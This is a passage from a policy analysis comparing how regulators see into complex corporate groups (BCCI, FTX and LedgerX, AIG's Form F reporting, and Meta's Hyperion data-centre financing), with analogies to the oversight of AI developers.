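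Lord Justice Bingham led the British inquiry into the supervision of BCCI. His report, which the Commons debated in November 1992, strongly criticised the Bank of England's decision to let BCCI take deposits. If a group's structure kept the Bank from finding out how it did business, Bingham wrote, the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a licence. Anthony Nelson, the minister defending the Bank, replied that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979, that BCCI was profitable, and that the law of the time let the Bank rely on a foreign authority's approval. All of this was true, but it doesn't answer Bingham, because BCCI's structure was the reason nobody had evidence, and that structure was no secret. A few years before 1979, John Heimann, then New York State's bank supervisor, found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no combined accounts, and he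 stopped its attempt to buy a New York bank through a front man.

### Visibility as a condition of a licence

Bingham thought that the most important lesson was to outlaw banking groups whose structures deny supervisors a clear view. Several authorities had already begun to do so. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), published that July, set four conditions for banks that operate across borders:

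- An authority in the bank's home country must supervise the whole group on a consolidated basis, and must be capable of doing it.
- Both the home authority and the host country's authority must consent before the bank opens an office in the host country.
- The home authority must have the right to collect information from the group's foreign offices.
- If the host authority finds that a bank falls short of these standards, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

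BCCI would have failed at the start if its home regulator had been required to show it could supervise the whole group, because Luxembourg said it could not. Britain would then have had good grounds to refuse the London branches, regardless of what it knew about the loans.

The standards were not law, and someone still had to decide which home supervisors were capable. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that they would not significantly improve matters and left gaps through which banks could avoid regulation. They did prove awkward to put into practice, and a working group of the Basel Committee and offshore supervisors produced *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), which has 29 recommendations for overcoming the obstacles. The United States had a similar difficulty. A 1991 law barred foreign banks that had no consolidated supervisor at home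 or would not open their records to American regulators, but *The Regulators* pointed out that a bank with a lax home supervisor could still enter.

The European Union put the idea into binding law in June 1995. The directive, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lists in its glossary as the *Post-BCCI Directive*, requires authorities to refuse or withdraw a financial firm's licence if the firm's "close links" with other people or companies are likely to prevent effective supervision. A close link exists where one company controls another or holds at least 20% of its votes or capital, or where the same person controls both. An applicant that belongs to a group must provide enough information at the outset for the authorities to monitor it, according to a summary by Parltrack, a website that follows European legislation. When the European Union (2000) combined its banking laws into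 one directive, it kept the rule and required banks that already had licences to satisfy it too.

Under the approach Nelson defended, the Bank of England needed evidence of wrongdoing before it could act against BCCI, so BCCI benefited whenever the Bank could not find a record. Under the close-links rule, the Bank could have refused BCCI a licence because those records were missing. The rule requires the applicant to show the supervisor its structure, which is reasonable because the applicant knows that structure and can usually change it. Alder Bank would have had to explain Alder Trading before it took its first deposit. Alder Holdings could have kept the trading company's books private, but then it could not have owned a bank.

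This burdens some honest groups whose structures are complicated for tax or historical reasons, because they must simplify them or pay lawyers to explain them. A cautious regulator might also turn away a sound foreign bank because it distrusts the home supervisor. These drawbacks seem tolerable for banks, which hold other people's savings and get valuable privileges in return.

A more serious weakness is that the authority can judge only the links it knows about. BCCI owned First American through front men who lied to the Federal Reserve, and it described ICIC Holdings as dormant. A close-links rule would have caught BCCI's open structure but probably not its secret holdings. Bingham also wanted auditors to have a legal duty to report what they found to the Bank of England, but this would help with hidden links only once the auditors had noticed them.

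Refusing a bank a licence at the outset does the public little harm, but withdrawing the licence once the bank is operating may cause the losses the supervisor fears. Bingham doubted that the Bank had lacked the power to act against BCCI. The close-links rule made that power explicit and so removed an excuse for not using it.

### What the CFTC could see of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit. FTX, once the world's third-largest cryptocurrency exchange, lent Alameda much of the money and cryptocurrency that customers kept on the exchange. John Ray, who became chief executive when the group filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, told Congress in *Testimony of John Ray III, CEO, FTX Debtors* (2022) that Alameda had been able to borrow customers' funds without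 any effective limit.

Much of Alameda's collateral came from the group itself. A memorandum by the House Financial Services Committee (2022) describes four cryptocurrency tokens that Alameda gave FTX as security for billions of dollars of loans. Affiliates of Bankman-Fried had issued the tokens, and FTX valued them in its accounts at $6.4 billion, probably far more than they would have sold for. FTX also held a large, undisclosed quantity of its own token, FTT, and valued it at a market price that reflected only the smaller number of tokens buyers knew about. The price would have collapsed if FTX had tried to sell its holding. American banking law bars a bank from accepting securities issued by an affiliate as collateral for loans to its affiliates, because such collateral loses its value just when the bank needs it.

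In early November, reports of trouble at Alameda led customers to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to pay them. About $8 billion was missing. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 related companies filed for bankruptcy.

Neither the main exchange nor its American counterpart, FTX.US, had registered with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American markets in futures and similar contracts. But FTX had bought LedgerX, a small company that the CFTC had regulated since 2017. LedgerX was an exchange and clearing house for contracts based on cryptocurrencies. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and makes sure that both get paid.

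Three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, testified that the agency could examine LedgerX closely but that its authority "stopped at that entity" (Senate Agriculture Committee, *Why Congress Needs to Act*, 2024). It could not inspect Alameda or the main exchange. It could prosecute fraud in the wider cryptocurrency market, but such cases generally began with a tip, after the harm had occurred.

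In December 2021 FTX applied to the CFTC to change LedgerX's clearing licence so that customers could trade with borrowed money without going through a broker. Behnam and his staff met Bankman-Fried and his team ten times in 14 months, all about this application. The agency collected about 1,500 public comments and held a public discussion. It had not made a decision when FTX withdrew the application on the day of the bankruptcy.

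The CFTC was in a position somewhat like that of a European bank supervisor reviewing an application, and FTX badly wanted its approval. Under a close-links rule, the CFTC could have asked to see the accounts of FTX and Alameda and let the application lapse if the answers were poor. Bankman-Fried might have given false answers, but FTX would have had difficulty producing audited figures on the loans between the two companies, and a refusal would have been informative.

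### Separation in place of visibility

LedgerX did not go bankrupt. Behnam told the senators that its customers' property was secure and that it could keep operating. Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says* quotes Kristin Johnson, another CFTC commissioner, as saying that, as far as the agency knew, no LedgerX customer assets had been compromised. The CFTC was defending its own record and asking Congress for more power, but Ray, who had little reason to flatter the agency, also described LedgerX as solvent and responsibly managed.

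LedgerX's customers' money survived because the rest of the FTX group could not reach it. LedgerX had to keep customers' cash and cryptocurrency separate from its own, and it held them with outside custodians. CFTC staff were in touch with both LedgerX and the custodians almost every day, so they did not have to rely on LedgerX alone for the balances. LedgerX also made customers put up in advance everything they could lose on a trade, so it had no loans to them that could go bad. Behnam observed that the same separation that kept the CFTC from looking into the other FTX companies also kept those companies from taking LedgerX's customers' money.

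Separation was a good substitute for visibility for this one purpose, because the CFTC didn't need to know or even suspect that Alameda was insolvent. The fixed limits on a bank's loans to its affiliates have the same advantage. Separation is also cheaper than supervising 130 companies around the world.

How well this separation works depends heavily on the checking, though. In 2011 the futures broker MF Global, which the CFTC also regulated, broke the separation rules by using customers' money for its own needs, and left a shortfall of about $1.6 billion. It is also unclear how hard anyone tested the separation at LedgerX. There is no public evidence that Bankman-Fried tried to take its customers' money and failed, and he had far larger sums to draw on at the main exchange.

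The wall also did not protect the more than one million FTX customers outside it. Separation would have helped them only if some authority had also imposed it on the main exchange. Behnam told the senators that with the right powers the CFTC could have prohibited FTX from mixing funds. That is plausible for a registered American exchange, but less so for one in the Bahamas that could decline to register.

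An AI developer has few assets that a custodian could guard in this way. A sister company can copy a model's weights and leave the original files in place, so counting the files would not reveal the copying, whereas checking an account would reveal missing bitcoin. The nearest equivalent to LedgerX's custodians would be a requirement for strict controls on who may copy the weights, with logs that an outsider checks. Separating assets would do even less to stop a parent from cutting the budget for safety tests. Money set aside for this year's tests might be safe, but the parent would still decide next year's budget.

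Separating a regulated company from the rest of its group also protects that company's customers. LedgerX's rules were for its own customers, but an accident with an AI model might harm people who have no connection with its developer. What the whole group does with the model matters to them, so a regulator would have to be able to see it.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

Alameda also invested in other companies. In 2021 the group put $500 million into Anthropic, then a new and little-known AI developer, and by early 2024 the holding amounted to about 7.8% of the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The shares had risen a great deal, helped by large investments from Amazon and Google, and were among the most valuable assets that FTX's bankruptcy estate could sell to repay creditors.

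In February 2024 a bankruptcy judge in Delaware approved a sale, after the estate reached a compromise with customers who had objected. The next month the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the holding, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* give the largest purchases:

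| Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment, linked to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala | 16.6 million | nearly $500 million |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.3 million | nearly $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | nearly 1.5 million | over $44 million |

The other buyers included the venture firm HOF Capital, the Ford Foundation and Jane Street's head of quantitative research, who personally spent $20 million, as Unchained reported. Everyone paid about $30 a share, which valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion. ATIC bought about 3% of the company. The estate sold the remaining shares later that year.

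FTX's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no votes. If so, they gave neither Bankman-Fried nor the later buyers a say in the company's decisions, and the sale changed only who would profit from it. If the shares had come with votes or a board seat, the bankruptcy would have put influence over a leading AI developer up for sale, and the seller would have had a duty to get the best result for FTX's creditors. A bankruptcy court is not set up to consider whether a buyer would be a suitable owner of an AI company, and no AI regulator existed to do so.

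Most tools for identifying affiliates would have missed this connection, because Alameda did not control Anthropic and its 7.8% stake was well below the 20% at which Europe's close-links rule starts to apply. A register of owners would have been more likely to show it, particularly one like New York's, which includes former owners from the past five years. But it would have listed Alameda as a shareholder without revealing that Alameda was relying on FTX customers' money.

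Anthropic was fortunate that Alameda had paid in full for its stake in the company. If Alameda had agreed to pay the $500 million in yearly instalments, Anthropic could have lost whatever was still unpaid in November 2022, when it was a young company with large computing bills and few other sources of money.

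## AIG: the enterprise risk report in insurance

LedgerX's customers kept their money because the rest of FTX could not reach it. State insurance regulators said much the same about the policyholders of American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, after the group ran out of cash in September 2008. They blamed an affiliate that no state regulated and described the insurance companies as sound. They were partly right, but they played down heavy losses in AIG's life insurers. After the rescue, the regulators tightened their rules on dealings with affiliates and began to require a yearly report on risks anywhere in an insurer's group. Many regulators have since found the reports disappointing.

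### Two bets on American mortgages

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the group's parent company, sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if the borrower defaults on a particular debt. At the end of 2007, Financial Products had sold this protection on more than $500 billion of debt. The dangerous part was the protection on just under $80 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans and bonds. Many of these CDOs depended on mortgages to people with poor credit.

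GAO explains that Financial Products had agreed to hand over more collateral as the CDOs lost value or as AIG's own condition worsened. It therefore had to pay much earlier than an ordinary insurer, which pays after a loss has occurred. If a bank had bought protection on a $100 million CDO and the market price fell to $70 million, Financial Products could owe the bank up to $30 million in cash, even if every borrower was still paying. Banks accepted its promises because AIG had a very strong credit rating, which the U.S. Treasury attributed to the strength and profits of the insurance companies.

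AIG's life insurers took on mortgage risk of their own through securities lending. They lent bonds to banks and brokers, which gave them cash as security and could get it back at short notice by returning the bonds. A cautious insurer would invest that cash in something safe and easy to sell. AIG put more than half of it into mortgage-backed securities, which paid more but were very hard to sell in 2008. The insurers had lent out more than $70 billion of bonds at the programme's height.

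AIG ran out of money over a few weeks:

- In August 2008 Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote that AIG was under increasing pressure for both capital and cash. Financial Products had recorded $26.2 billion of losses on its swaps and posted $16.5 billion of collateral, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.
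- On 15 September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled the banks to still more collateral. AIG's share price fell 79% in two weeks, and the company could not pay everyone in full, according to the U.S. Senate record of a later hearing.
- On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80%.
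- Between 12 and 30 September, the firms that had borrowed the insurers' bonds asked for about $24 billion of their cash back.

The first loan was not enough, and the government's commitments reached about $182 billion. AIG later disclosed where much of the early money went. By the end of 2008, $43.7 billion had gone to firms in the securities lending programme and $22.4 billion to swap buyers as collateral. Another $27.1 billion went to swap buyers through Maiden Lane III, a special purpose vehicle. It used a loan from the New York Fed to buy the CDOs from the banks, which agreed in exchange to cancel the swaps. Because the banks also kept $35 billion of collateral, they recovered the full face value of what they had insured. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered everything it put into AIG, plus nearly $23 billion.

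### What the supervisors saw

Regulators in 20 states oversaw AIG's American insurers, and the Treasury counted more than 130 foreign governments with a role in its business abroad. State regulators could review an insurer's dealings with its affiliates, but Financial Products had made its swap contracts with outside banks, so the swaps never came up for review. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, testified that no state regulated Financial Products (Insurance Journal, 2009). State examiners did know about the securities lending and had raised it with AIG before the crisis. The company was shrinking the programme, but tens of billions of dollars were still outstanding in September 2008.

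The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a small federal agency for savings banks, or thrifts, was responsible for supervising the whole group. AIG came under the OTS by buying a thrift in 1999, and Dinallo argued that the company had in this way chosen its own main regulator. In later testimony, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) put the thrift's assets at $1.1 billion. The whole group had about $1 trillion before the crisis. emptywheel's *Joe Baca* (2009), a blog post on a congressional hearing, reports that Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the OTS was mainly concerned with protecting the thrift and that a company of AIG's size needed a stronger and better-funded regulator.

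The OTS did look at Financial Products, and on 10 March 2008 it wrote to AIG that the parent's oversight of the unit lacked "critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity", as reported in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). The criticism was fair but late. Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, testified that AIG had stopped selling such swaps in 2005, according to emptywheel's *Financial Services AIG Hearing Liveblog, Panel 1*, so better controls in 2008 could not keep them off AIG's books. The urgent question by then was how much cash the swaps might require. Polakoff conceded that the OTS had not fully assessed how far the contracts were exposed to falling prices or a downgrade of AIG, and that it bore some responsibility, according to Consumer Watchdog. Congress abolished the agency in its 2010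 financial reforms.

Many authorities were already involved with AIG, so one can argue that it needed better risk managers rather than more regulation, and that creditors would have learned to check their counterparties if the government had let them take losses. This is a good reason to doubt that another agency would have helped. It is a weaker objection to giving the existing agencies better information, because the states had the strongest duty to protect policyholders and could not see the swaps.

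### Were the insurance companies sound?

AIG's managers and the state regulators had a reasonable case that the group's insurance companies were sound. Rob Schimek, finance chief of AIG's property and casualty business, described the crisis as a "question of liquidity, not of capital" in InsuranceNewsNet's *A Look Back at the AIG Meltdown*. The group had nearly $80 billion of shareholders' equity, but most of it was in the insurance companies. State law limited the dividends the parent could take from them, so Financial Products could not use that money to meet its collateral calls. Dinallo argued that the government had to rescue AIG because Financial Products had dealings with almost every major bank, not because of the insurers.

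Regulators could relax these limits. On 15 September 2008, New York's governor, David Paterson, announced that the state would let AIG draw $20 billion from its insurance subsidiaries in exchange for other assets. The Federal Reserve's loan made the plan unnecessary, but the state had been ready to relax its rules when the parent company most needed cash, much as the Federal Reserve had done for two large banks in 2007.

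Securities lending is the larger problem for the regulators' account, because the life insurers owned the bonds and bore the losses, which exceeded $20 billion in 2008. AIG had to put new capital into these companies, which it could do only with government support. Polakoff named both securities lending and the swaps as causes of AIG's rapid decline. A month before the rescue, Coffey had listed investment losses, mainly from securities lending, first among his six concerns about AIG.

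The regulators replied that the programme would have been manageable if Financial Products had not frightened everyone who dealt with AIG. The insurers, they argued, could then have held their mortgage securities until prices recovered. There is some evidence for this, since the New York Fed bought many of the securities through another special purpose vehicle, Maiden Lane II, and eventually made a profit. But it had paid only about half of their face value, so its profit does not show that the insurers would have avoided a loss.

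On balance, the property and casualty insurers were probably sound, while some of the life insurers needed outside money. The life insurers might have absorbed their loss over years, but panic about Financial Products forced them to meet it within weeks. Most of the witnesses had interests to protect. The states wanted to keep the federal government from taking over insurance regulation, the OTS had reason to share the blame, and AIG needed to keep its customers.

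### Dealings between an insurer and its affiliates: Forms B and D

American states regulate insurance, but their commissioners draft model laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and each state decides whether to enact them. The model law on insurance groups dates from 1969. Regulators had begun to suspect that companies were forming holding companies to get around insurance statutes, according to *The Next Iteration of Holding Company Regulation*, an analysis by the insurers' trade association NAMIC. The NAIC revised the law substantially at the end of 2010 in response to the financial crisis, and to the AIG bailout in particular, as Carrier Management (2013) reported.

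The current text of NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021) requires an insurer that belongs to a group to register every year on Form B. The insurer must identify every member of the group and describe its loans, guarantees, service contracts, reinsurance and dividends involving affiliates. It must also attach the accounts of whoever controls the group.

An insurer must file Form D with the commissioner 30 days before a large transaction and explain why the terms are fair and reasonable. Brokers, by comparison, give the SEC two business days' notice of large withdrawals. The commissioner can forbid the transaction, but if the commissioner does not respond within the 30 days, the insurer may go ahead. Some insurers still prefer to wait for written clearance of a significant deal, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

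Suppose that Alder Holdings also owned a property insurer with assets of $1,000 million, a surplus (assets less debts) of $200 million and net income of $15 million last year. These thresholds would apply to it:

| What the insurer does | Rule in the model law | Threshold for Alder's insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a loan or guarantee on Form B | More than 0.5% of assets | $5 million |
| Gives notice of a loan, sale or investment | 3% of assets or 25% of surplus, whichever is less | $30 million |
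| Gives notice of a guarantee | More than 0.5% of assets or 10% of surplus, whichever is less | $5 million |
| Gives notice of a service or management contract | Any amount | None |
| Gives notice of an "extraordinary" dividend | More than 10% of surplus or a year's net income, whichever is less, over 12 months | $15 million (ignoring unpaid income from earlier years) |

An insurer may not split a deal into smaller ones to stay below a threshold. It must also notify the commissioner of a large loan to an outsider who will pass the money to an affiliate. If an insurer goes ahead with a deal that the commissioner would have rejected, the commissioner can order it to stop and, after a hearing, to undo the contract.

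Changes that the NAIC adopted in 2021 require an affiliate that runs an insurer's computers or handles its claims to keep working if the insurer fails, as long as the affiliate receives payment for the new work. The affiliate has no automatic right to cancel. The detailed terms are in the NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Model Regulation with Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a draft update of the rules that accompany the model law. An AI developer that depended on a sister company for computing would benefit from a similar guarantee.

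### The enterprise risk report: Form F

AIG's swaps would not have appeared on Form B or Form D, because no insurer was a party to them. Form F, which the NAIC added in 2010, is meant to cover such risks. The model law defines enterprise risk as any activity or event involving an insurer's affiliates that, "if not remedied promptly", is likely to materially harm the finances or liquidity of the insurer or the group.

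**Who files.** A broker files its own section 17(h) report on its affiliates, but Form F comes from the "ultimate controlling person", the person or company at the top of the group that nobody else controls. Having the parent file is a considerable improvement, because it knows things it might not tell its subsidiary. The controlling person files once a year with the group's lead state, whose commissioner usually acts for all the states concerned. The law presumes that anyone with 10% of the votes has control, though a shareholder can rebut this. McDermott's *NAIC Continues Multiyear Plan to Expand Scrutiny of Certain Filings* reports that New York reminded the industry in 2022 that a smaller shareholder may have control too.

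**What they report.** The filer must cover ten topics, to the best of its knowledge and belief, unless Form B already deals with them:

- material developments in strategy, internal audit findings, compliance or risk management;
- purchases and sales of insurers, and reorganisations of the group's financial companies;
- changes in shareholdings of 10% or more of the votes;
- investigations, regulatory action and lawsuits that could significantly affect the group;
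- the business plan, with a summary of strategy for the next 12 months;
- material concerns that a supervisory college raised in the past year;
- the group's capital resources and the pattern of its distributions;
- actual or possible downgrades by rating agencies;
- guarantees within the group, and where the cash would come from if someone called on them;
- any other material development that senior managers think could harm the group.

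A thorough answer on ratings and guarantees would have been useful at AIG, because the parent guaranteed Financial Products' obligations and a downgrade triggered demands for cash. But the filer judges what counts as a risk. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, the head of Financial Products, told investors he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on the swaps. If AIG's parent shared that belief, it could honestly have left them off the form. The filer also doesn't have to estimate the size of any risk, and it may attach its latest SEC filing instead of writing a new answer, or state that it has found no enterprise risk.

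**If the parent withholds information.** Failure to file on time violates the law. Every member of the group must also give the insurer complete and accurate information that it reasonably needs to comply. Beyond that, the commissioner can take several steps:

1. Order the insurer to produce records that it or its affiliates hold, and other information that it can obtain by contract, by law or in some other way.
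2. If the insurer says that it cannot get the information, require it to explain why in detail and to name whoever has it.
3. If the explanation has no merit, fine the insurer for each day of delay, or suspend or revoke its licence, after notice and a hearing.
4. If the insurer disobeys the order, examine the affiliates directly and issue subpoenas, which a court can enforce.

An officer who knowingly files a false report to deceive the commissioner can go to prison. Anyone buying control of an insurer must promise to file Form F and to answer later questions about enterprise risk. If the buyer violates the acquisition rules in a way that hides this risk, the commissioner can block the insurer's dividends or put the insurer under supervision.

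These powers depend heavily on the insurer's licence, because a distant parent may ignore a state subpoena but will seldom want its insurer to lose the right to do business. They work best against a parent that refuses to answer, since one that gives vague answers on time is much harder to punish.

The enterprise risk report is confidential, and nobody can obtain it through a public-records request or a private lawsuit. The lead state may share it with another state's commissioner only if that state protects it similarly. After hearing from the affected companies, a commissioner can publish it without the insurer's consent if publication would serve policyholders, shareholders or the public.

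States adopted the form at different speeds. Rules took effect in eleven states in July 2013, according to Carrier Management, and the NAIC made the form a condition of state accreditation from January 2016 (NAIC, 2018). Missouri requires the report only if its insurance director asks for it, according to the statute on FindLaw. Texas exempts some charitable foundations and trusts that have controlled an insurer since 1991 or earlier, if the insurer dates from before 1910 and meets several other conditions, so the exemption probably covers few companies.

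An AI developer's parent would have to file Form F only if the group also included an insurer. Even then, the form covers only enterprise risk, which is defined in purely financial terms. A parent that cut a developer's safety testing to save money might improve the group's finances in the short run and so have nothing to report.

### Solvency assessments, colleges and group capital

The NAIC adopted a model law on the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) in September 2012. In an ORSA, an insurer or its group describes how it manages risk, assesses its main risks in normal and stressed conditions, and judges whether it will have enough capital over roughly the next one to three years. A senior executive signs the summary of the assessment and confirms that the board has received it. An insurer is exempt if its annual premiums are below $500 million and its group's are below $1 billion.

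The ORSA is more demanding than Form F because the company must explain its reasoning, preferably with figures. However, it usually covers less of the group. NAIC's *Comparison of Form F and ORSA Reporting Requirements* (2018) found that most companies prepared the ORSA for the insurance part of the group and wrote little or nothing about the rest. An ORSA with that scope could have covered AIG's securities lending and omitted Financial Products.

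For groups that operate abroad, the model law lets a commissioner set up or join a supervisory college and charge the insurer for the cost. The college can plan for a crisis but has no authority of its own. A 2014 amendment makes one authority the group-wide supervisor for each of the largest international groups. These are groups with premiums from at least three countries, at least 10% of their premiums from outside the United States, and either $50 billion of assets or $10 billion of premiums, and AIG would easily have qualified. The group-wide supervisor can request information from any member of the group, but to compel a foreign member to reduce a risk, it still needs the help of that member's own regulator.

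In December 2020 the NAIC added the group capital calculation, a yearly comparison of how much capital the whole group, including its non-insurance companies, has and how much it needs. Some groups are exempt, including those that already make a similar calculation for the Federal Reserve. Insurers may not advertise their results, because the NAIC does not intend the calculation as a ranking.

A second tool from December 2020, the liquidity stress test, is more relevant to AIG's problem because AIG ran out of cash before it ran out of capital. The test estimates whether an insurer could raise enough cash in a crisis. Insurers above certain size thresholds must now take part, and securities lending is one of the activities that can bring an insurer into the test.

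### The European Union's reports on conglomerates

The European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002 covers groups with substantial business in both insurance and banking or investment services. At least once a year, each group reports to a single coordinating supervisor on its risk concentrations and on significant intra-group transactions involving its regulated companies. Risk concentrations are exposures anywhere in the group that are large enough to threaten a regulated member. A transaction is significant by default if it exceeds 5% of the group's total capital requirement, but the coordinator can choose another threshold. Groups have used standard templates for these reports since the end of 2023.

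Form F has no equivalent to the report on risk concentrations. That report would have suited AIG well because Financial Products and the life insurers had both bet on American mortgages, and a supervisor needed to add their exposures together to see how much the group could lose. The directive did not give supervisors that total at AIG. In 2007 European authorities accepted the OTS's supervision of the group as equivalent to their own, but the OTS had not fully assessed the swaps.

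### Whether Form F has caught problems

There is little public evidence that it has, and regulators' assessments are discouraging. In NAIC's *Form F Effectiveness Survey Results* (2016), 36 insurance departments rated the process a few months after it became an accreditation requirement. Twenty-one called it somewhat effective, ten ineffective, and only three effective or very effective. The other two had not yet received a report.

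Many parents had answered "None" or "No changes" to the questions. Large groups often referred to their public filings, and others listed risks that could affect any insurer. Many included little or nothing about their non-insurance businesses, although these were the main reason for the form. Sixteen departments thought the definition of enterprise risk was unclear. Some objected to the words "if not remedied promptly", because a company could read them as permission to omit any risk it believed it was managing. AIG's managers could have read them that way in 2007.

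The NAIC's 2018 comparison reached a similar conclusion. Its staff wrote that Form F did not generally appear to be fulfilling its purpose, because companies reported few risks and gave little detail about them. This was true even where regulators already knew about significant exposures. Those regulators had evidently learned of the exposures in some other way, but the sparse reporting suggests that the form would be unreliable for a risk that nobody had yet noticed.

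Later that year, the NAIC published its guide to completing the form, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2018) traced the guide to the complaints of 2016. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they have improved. Neither NAIC assessment gives an example of a failure that Form F helped prevent. The ten topics have not changed since 2010, and the draft of July 2026 would not change them.

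Some departments said in the survey that reports had become more useful after they discussed them with the companies. One suggested that regulators raise the form's topics at meetings with insurers, where an analyst could ask for clarification and would probably learn more than from a written answer.

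## Meta and xAI: data centres financed through separate companies

AIG's swaps escaped state regulators because no insurer was a party to them. An AI developer's debts can be hard to see for a similar reason when a separate company borrows the money and the developer promises only to pay rent. In October 2025 Meta and xAI each made such a deal, Meta for a data centre costing about $27 billion and xAI for up to $20 billion of chips. Meta has kept the borrowing out of its own accounts with its auditor's agreement, although it could bear most of the loss if it left the site early. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has had to record much of the financing for the chips as its own debt.

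### How the Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It will have at least nine buildings and, at first, two gigawatts of AI computing, according to Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*. Meta could have borrowed the money for it directly. Instead it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private lending. Meta (2025) announced the main terms, and later filings and press reports supplied others:

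- Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%.
- The two sides agreed to pay the development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions, which comes to $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. This pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Chips are not on the list.
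- Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle that holds Blue Owl's share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to large investors. They pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them and BlackRock's funds more than $3 billion, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (2026).
- Meta manages the construction and the property. From 2029 it will rent the whole campus on four-year leases, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total.
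- If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture.

Beignet raised $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the costs. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent before 2029, so much of the extra money presumably covers interest until then.

Bisnow reports that tenants of data centres this large usually sign leases of at least ten years. Meta wanted a shorter commitment because it does not know how much computing it will need. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in mid-2025 that outside financing could give the company flexibility if its requirements changed. Few lenders would finance a $27 billion site backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta offered compensation. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this promise set off a bidding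 war among lenders.

### Who loses if Meta leaves early

The promise is a "residual value guarantee". Each building has a threshold value. If Meta leaves when the building is worth less than its threshold, and certain other conditions hold, Meta pays the venture the difference. The thresholds total about $28 billion and fall over time, according to Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026).

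Suppose that Meta gives up the whole campus in 2033, when the first leases end, and that the thresholds then total $25 billion (an invented figure). The campus cost $27 billion. If the owners share whatever is left in proportion to their stakes, the loss divides as follows:

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Loss on the $27 billion cost | Meta pays under the guarantee | Meta's loss as part-owner | Loss to Blue Owl's funds and their lenders |
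|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | none | nothing | none | none |
| $20 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $10 billion | $17 billion | $15 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

Meta owns a fifth of the venture, but in the worst of these cases it bears about nine-tenths of the loss. Without the guarantee, Blue Owl's side would lose $13.6 billion.

The lenders would probably do better than the table suggests, because Meta would also have paid about $12.3 billion in rent by 2033. Four years of interest on the bonds would take about $7.2 billion of that, leaving about $5 billion for running costs, repayments and profit.

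The guarantee is likely to cost Meta most when the lenders most need it. Meta would have the strongest reason to leave if demand for AI computing had collapsed, and a vast data centre in Louisiana would then be hard to let or sell. In *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment*, Goldman (2025) relays a comparison with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, many of which lay idle while the debt used to build them remained.

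Meta also bears the risk of delays and unexpected construction costs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, an Italian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The article describes the guarantee as covering the bonds in full, but according to Meta's own filing, the payment is capped and conditional. The lenders therefore still bear some risk. The guarantee expires in about 2045, four years before the bonds mature, and depends on Meta's ability to pay.

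Investors have become more cautious about such deals. By September 2026, the bonds traded at 94.4 cents on the dollar, giving PIMCO a paper loss of roughly $1 billion, according to Protos. By then, Meta had repeated the arrangement for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds as the 80% owner. That vehicle, Sopaipilla Investor, had to offer about 7.5% on $12.5 billion of bonds, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. Part of the increase may reflect generally higher interest rates, but these bonds also paid an unusually wide margin over US government debt.

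### Why Meta does not count Hyperion as its own

A company normally includes another entity in its accounts if it holds most of the votes. This rule fails when a company can control an entity without holding most of its votes. Suppose that an outside investor held all the shares in Alder Property, the invented company that owned an office building, but Alder Holdings decided what Alder Property bought and guaranteed its debts. The rule would put Alder Property outside the group.

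American accountants call such an entity a variable interest entity (VIE), and they apply a different test to it. McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, quotes the version in the guide of the audit firm EY. A company must consolidate a VIE if it meets both of these conditions:

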